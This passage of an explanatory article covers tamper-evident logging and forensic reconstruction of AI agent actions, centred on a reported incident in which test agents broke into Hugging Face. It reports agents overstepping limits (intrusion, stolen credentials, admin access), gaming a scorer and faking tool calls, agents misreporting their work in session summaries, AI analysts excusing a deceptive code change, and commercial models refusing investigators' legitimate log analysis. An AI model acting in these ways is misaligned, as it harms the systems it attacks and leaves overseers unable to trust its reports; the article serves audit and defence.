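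Remote attestation addresses that problem with hardware. A trusted execution environment is an area of a computer that the processor isolates, so that even an administrator cannot read or alter the program inside. An attested gateway could work as follows:

1. The company publishes the gateway's source code, and an auditor builds the program and computes its hash.
2. The hardware hashes the program it loads into the isolated area.
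3. The gateway creates a signing key there, and the hardware signs a statement containing the program's hash and the matching public key.
4. The auditor checks the hardware's signature, compares the two program hashes, and uses the public key to verify the log entries.

If everything matches, the published program wrote the entries, even though it ran on the company's machine. The company could not have secretly added a line of code that leaves exports of customer data out of the log.

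In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built something similar for a guardrail, a program that checks an agent's inputs and outputs. Verification failed, as it should, in all ten trials with modified guardrail code and in all 200 trials with a changed response or attestation. Running in the isolated area made responses and guardrail checks 25% to 38% slower, and each attestation took about 0.1 seconds. The server cost 19 cents an hour instead of one cent. The slowdown and expense are acceptable for a support agent, but the experiment did not test whether a log was complete.

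The auditor still has to trust the cloud provider and the program. Jin and colleagues assume that the provider measures the program correctly and protects the hardware's keys, and that the program has no flaw that would let the agent take control of it. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of an attestation also depends on an up-to-date list of approved program versions.

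Attestation also does not show whether the services behind the gateway are honest. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) reports tests in which attackers could easily impersonate tool servers that had no attestation of their own. An attested gateway would still log "refund complete" from a fake payment server. *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes a different kind of proof, in which an outside notary helps to certify what a genuine web server sent, without learning the content. This proof relies on an honest notary instead of trusted hardware. It covers only the exchanges that the company chooses to prove, so it cannot reveal any that the company leaves out.

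| | Comparison with a second record | Attested gateway |
|---|---|---|
| What an outsider can check | Whether two accounts of the same actions agree | Which program wrote the log |
| Whom the outsider must trust | Whoever keeps the second record | The hardware maker, often a cloud provider, and the program's code |
| What can go unnoticed | Actions that appear in neither record | Actions that bypass the gateway, and false results from tools |

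The two remedies work well together. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes recorders with signing keys in trusted hardware at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory changes and delegation. Each channel has its own sequence numbers, so an entry removed later leaves a gap. An action outside these channels gets no number, so it leaves no gap. The design therefore requires the operator to publish a signed list of known unrecorded channels before the agent starts work. An investigator could then tell whether a record was never made or has disappeared. The paper proposes this architecture but does not test it.

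For the support company, the better first step is to compare its log with the mail server's and payment provider's records, because those already exist. Attestation is worth adding for actions that only the company's own systems record, such as the export. It needs to be combined with the locked network and gateway-held passwords that Kodathala recommends, because even an attested gateway can't record calls it never receives.

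### An email that the agent's log lacks

Suppose a fault in the gateway had kept the email to the outside address out of the log. The sequence numbers have no gap, because the gateway never assigned the email a number, and the log matches the witness's checkpoint from 14:08. An auditor now compares the gateway's log with the mail server's.

The auditor first gets the mail server's log from the team that runs it, not from the team that runs the agent, and checks that both logs cover the same period and use the same time zone. She then matches entries by the mail server's identifier and confirms that the recipients and attachment hashes agree. Each delivery can account for only one entry in the agent's log. For the ten minutes from 14:00, the comparison looks like this:

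| Mail server's log | Agent's log | Result |
|---|---|---|
| mx-88211, reply to a customer | Email with the same identifier and recipient | Match |
| mx-88213, customers.csv to lists@outside-firm.example | No entry | Missing from the agent's log |
| No delivery | Reply to another customer, marked as accepted under mx-88214 | No support for the entry |

The unsupported entry could be invented, or the mail server's log could be missing the delivery. The auditor can ask that customer whether the reply arrived.

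The missing entry is more serious. The attachment has the same hash as the file the agent exported a moment earlier, but this does not prove that the agent sent it, because an employee could have found the file and used the agent's mail account. Further records can narrow down the explanation:

| Additional evidence | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The model provider's copy contains a request to send this email | The agent requested the email and the gateway failed to log it |
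| The provider's copy contains a script that sends email, and the machine's log shows that it ran | The agent bypassed the gateway |
| The provider's copies are complete and contain neither, and an employee's computer logged in to the mail account at 14:06 | A person sent the email |

If the auditor finds the request in the provider's copy, she can conclude that the agent asked for the email and that the mail server delivered it. If she also suspects the company's mail team, she can ask the outside firm for its copy of the message.

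The company should append the missing email as a new entry, as it would a corrected risk score, and the entry should name the auditor, the evidence and the date of discovery. It should also run the same comparison every day. Zhao suggests naming a second writer for each kind of important action. For this agent, that would be the mail server for emails, the payment provider for refunds and the customer database for exports. If the agent had uploaded the customer file to a website instead, the mail server would not have recorded it, and the auditor would have needed a record of the company's outgoing network connections.

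## Reconstructing an incident from agent logs

In July 2026, investigators had to reconstruct thousands of actions by AI agents that had broken into Hugging Face's production systems while OpenAI was testing them. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside researchers published separate accounts based on different records.

### The logs Hugging Face had

Hugging Face's own logs covered what reached its platform and what ran there, but not what the agents did elsewhere. For that, the company relied on some of the agents' logs, which it retrieved while shutting the agents out. The logs were on a server that a third party had rented from a cloud provider and that the agents had taken over as a base.

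The company described its method in a technical timeline dated 27 July, whose summary appears in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators extracted the agents' actions from the retrieved logs and matched them to shell commands and to code submitted to the server. They then looked for the same activity in the logs of Hugging Face's own systems. They found about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, with an average of fewer than three actions each.

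The agents had administrator access to the outside server, so they could have edited or deleted its logs before Hugging Face copied them. If a command in those logs matches activity on Hugging Face's platform, the company has a second record of it. Otherwise, its only evidence is a log that the agents could have changed. The figure of 17,600 is a minimum, because it counts only the actions that Hugging Face could recover.

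Some of the recovered material was unreadable at first because the agents had split their data into pieces and encrypted it. Hugging Face decoded most of it. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), investigators found four times as many exposed secrets, such as passwords and access keys, after reproducing the encryption key as they had with a plain scan of the logs. A company that stopped after the plain scan might have left three quarters of its exposed secrets in use.

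Most of the 17,600 actions failed. Hugging Face found that these failures hid the route that worked, according to excerpts in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The failures also made it impractical to reconstruct the incident by hand. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI agents analysed the actions in hours instead of days, rebuilding the timeline, listing the credentials the attackers had touched, and separating real damage from decoys. The disclosure gives no error rate for this work.

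Hugging Face first tried commercial models, which refused to help because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Any company that plans to use AI in an investigation should test beforehand whether its model will process logs containing attack commands.

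### What OpenAI's records added

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI could identify two models, an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, and knew both had been taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's August report also describes a message board that the agents had improvised inside its network, although they were supposed to work in isolation.

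OpenAI also had earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity, and staff traced it to a run of the same test. The on-call team advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service, but the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Better log protection would not have helped, because staff had the evidence but misjudged its importance.

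*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered that they had been investigating the same incident for several days. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

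OpenAI then let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, examine its records over six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. The researchers counted about 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which took part in the attack, whereas Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent".

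The agents' reasoning also suggested to Wijk and colleagues that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hugging Face had concluded from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. When an AI classified 100 of the agents by primary motive, about 60% wanted information about the scorer and about 30% wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. The researchers did not check these classifications in detail, and the two motives often overlapped.

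Any agent could post to the message board under any name, so the researchers identified who wrote messages by tracing them to the agents' transcripts. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. At least one agent then acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

OpenAI set the dates the outside team could investigate, supplied the data and could redact non-public information. For the first two visits it provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third it added a much fuller set, and the researchers revised their report substantially. Even genuine transcripts can give a wrong picture when they are only a selection. The researchers had thought, for example, that one recurring name referred to a phase of a project, when it belonged to an agent.

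### Gaps that tamper evidence would have closed

To estimate how much was missing, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the messages. But many transcripts were missing small pieces, often because an agent's computing environment had been reset to an earlier state. They therefore estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of activity on the board. This method cannot measure what the agents did without using the board.

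At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, also included tool calls that agents had faked. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears with the output "SPOOFTEST". The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks, but OpenAI used no such scorer. The researchers found only small, obvious tests of this technique, but a more careful forgery would have been harder to notice.

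Tamper evidence would have helped with some of these problems:

| Gap | Would tamper evidence have closed it? | What else would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Agents could have edited the message board before OpenAI copied it | Yes, for messages covered by an earlier outside checkpoint | An earlier copy |
| Agents could have edited the logs on the outside server | Yes, if that server had already been sending checkpoints elsewhere | Matching entries in Hugging Face's logs |
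| Resets erased recent activity | Only in part, because a checkpoint can reveal a loss but not restore the entries | Sending each entry to another machine at once |
| Agents faked tool calls | No, because the entries were false from the start | A record made beyond the agents' reach |
| Agents exchanged files through other services | No | Network logs and those services' records |
| Hugging Face could not decode all the data | No | The remaining encryption keys |

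The message board is the clearest case for checkpoints. By the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out. If OpenAI had sent regular checkpoints of the board to a witness, the researchers could have checked for alterations to every message up to the last checkpoint before the agents gained access.

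Such an incident is hard to prepare for. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face ran the outside server, so neither could have set up checkpoints there in advance.

### AI analysts that sided with the agents

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. This took about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the researchers could check only parts of it. The model once missed a large amount of data while drawing a chart, and another time reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.

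It also often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face, with a description that made it look like a harmless diagnostic. The AI's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second AI to review the case, it suggested that the first AI might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

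GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that carried out the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying in its analysis but were not confident they would have noticed. An investigator would do better to use a model from a different developer. A person should also check every important finding against the original entries, because both human and AI readers often fail to notice altered records.

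### What agents leave out of their own reports

The quickest way to find out what an agent did is to read the summary it writes at the end of a session. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such summaries with the harness's logs in 5,115 real programming sessions. For each session they calculated:

omission = 1 − (logged actions that the report mentions ÷ all logged actions)

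On average, reports omitted 90.6% of actions, so they mentioned about one in eleven. Much of this is because the reports were short relative to the sessions. The median session had 59 actions, the median report made four claims, and the study matched each claim to at most one action. Even an honest report with four claims about 59 actions would omit at least 93% of them.

False claims are a bigger problem for an investigator. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another said it had uploaded its changes, but its log contains no upload. The reports also resembled the agents' original plans more closely when the agents had departed from those plans, which is when an investigator most needs an accurate account.

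Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also had an AI judge whether the logs supported the agents' claims, and checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The AI had accepted 66 of those claims, but the human check supported only 36. Like the AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation, it gave the agents too much credit.

### Searching fields instead of text

Since summaries leave out so much, an investigator has to search the log itself. Besides the search for a policy check, Bindschaedler and colleagues tried the Agent Flight Recorder's separate fields on other questions. The table gives the precision of each search, meaning the share of its results that are correct:

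| What the investigator wants to find | Text search | Precision | Precision of field search |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy check on a destructive command | 79 results, 1 correct | 0.013 | 1.0 |
| Whether another agent delegated the command | 13 results, 1 correct | 0.077 | 1.0 |
| The entry that read a test environment's settings | 2 results, 1 correct | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The test behind these large differences was small and artificial. The researchers made up three incidents and ran each search once, and each row of the table has only one correct answer. The comparison was also uneven, because the field search for the policy check specified the exact name of the rule, while the text search looked for any mention of policy evaluations or guardrails. A text search for the rule's name might have done just as well, and an investigator who did not know the name could not have run that field search.

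Links between entries may be the more useful feature. In one incident, the researchers tried to trace a harmful action back to the document that caused it. Text search of the plain log recovered none of the chain between the two, because its entries did not refer to one another. The structured log included those references, and searching it recovered the whole chain.

### An order of work

An investigator who receives an agent's log after an incident should work in this order:

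1. **Preserve copies.** Copy the logs to read-only storage before anyone restarts or cleans a machine, and record who made each copy and when. Keep the keys that decrypt the payloads and suspend any scheduled erasure. Ask the model provider and other outside parties to preserve their records too. OpenAI took this step on 5 July, when it preserved the compromised service's storage after taking the service offline.
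2. **Verify against checkpoints.** Find the latest outside checkpoint that matches the log, then estimate when an intruder or agent could first have written to the log. Entries covered by a checkpoint from before that time are the safest. Treat any written after it as doubtful.
3. **Reconcile with other records.** Compare the log with records from other systems in both directions, after correcting for differences between their clocks. Look for shared identifiers, such as the credentials that linked the two companies' investigations. If there are too many entries to compare, take a random sample from the other record and see how many are missing from the log.
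4. **Sort by risk score, and sample the low scores.** Read the highest-scoring actions first, then a random selection of the rest.

The first three steps come before sorting because a risk score is only as reliable as the log entry it is based on, and an action missing from the log has no score. SIEM alerts can help investigators choose where to start, but at Hugging Face several security tools raised alerts that nobody connected in time.

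Sorting can save a lot of reading. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed a public collection of sessions in which only 1,148 of 355,942 actions (0.3%) matched a pattern for commands that are hard to reverse. The investigator should also separate failed actions, which can show what an agent was trying to do, from successful ones, which determine what has to be repaired.

Suppose a log contains 17,600 actions, 600 of them with high risk scores. The investigator reads all 600 and a random 300 of the other 17,000. If none of the 300 is relevant to the incident, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the low-scoring actions are relevant. But 1% of 17,000 is 170 actions, and one of them could be the cause.

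She should therefore also trace each serious action back to its sources. In the support agent's session, the email scored 100 and the export 50, but reading the customer's record scored only 15. If somebody had hidden an instruction in that record, an investigator who read only the high-scoring entries would find the leak but not its cause.
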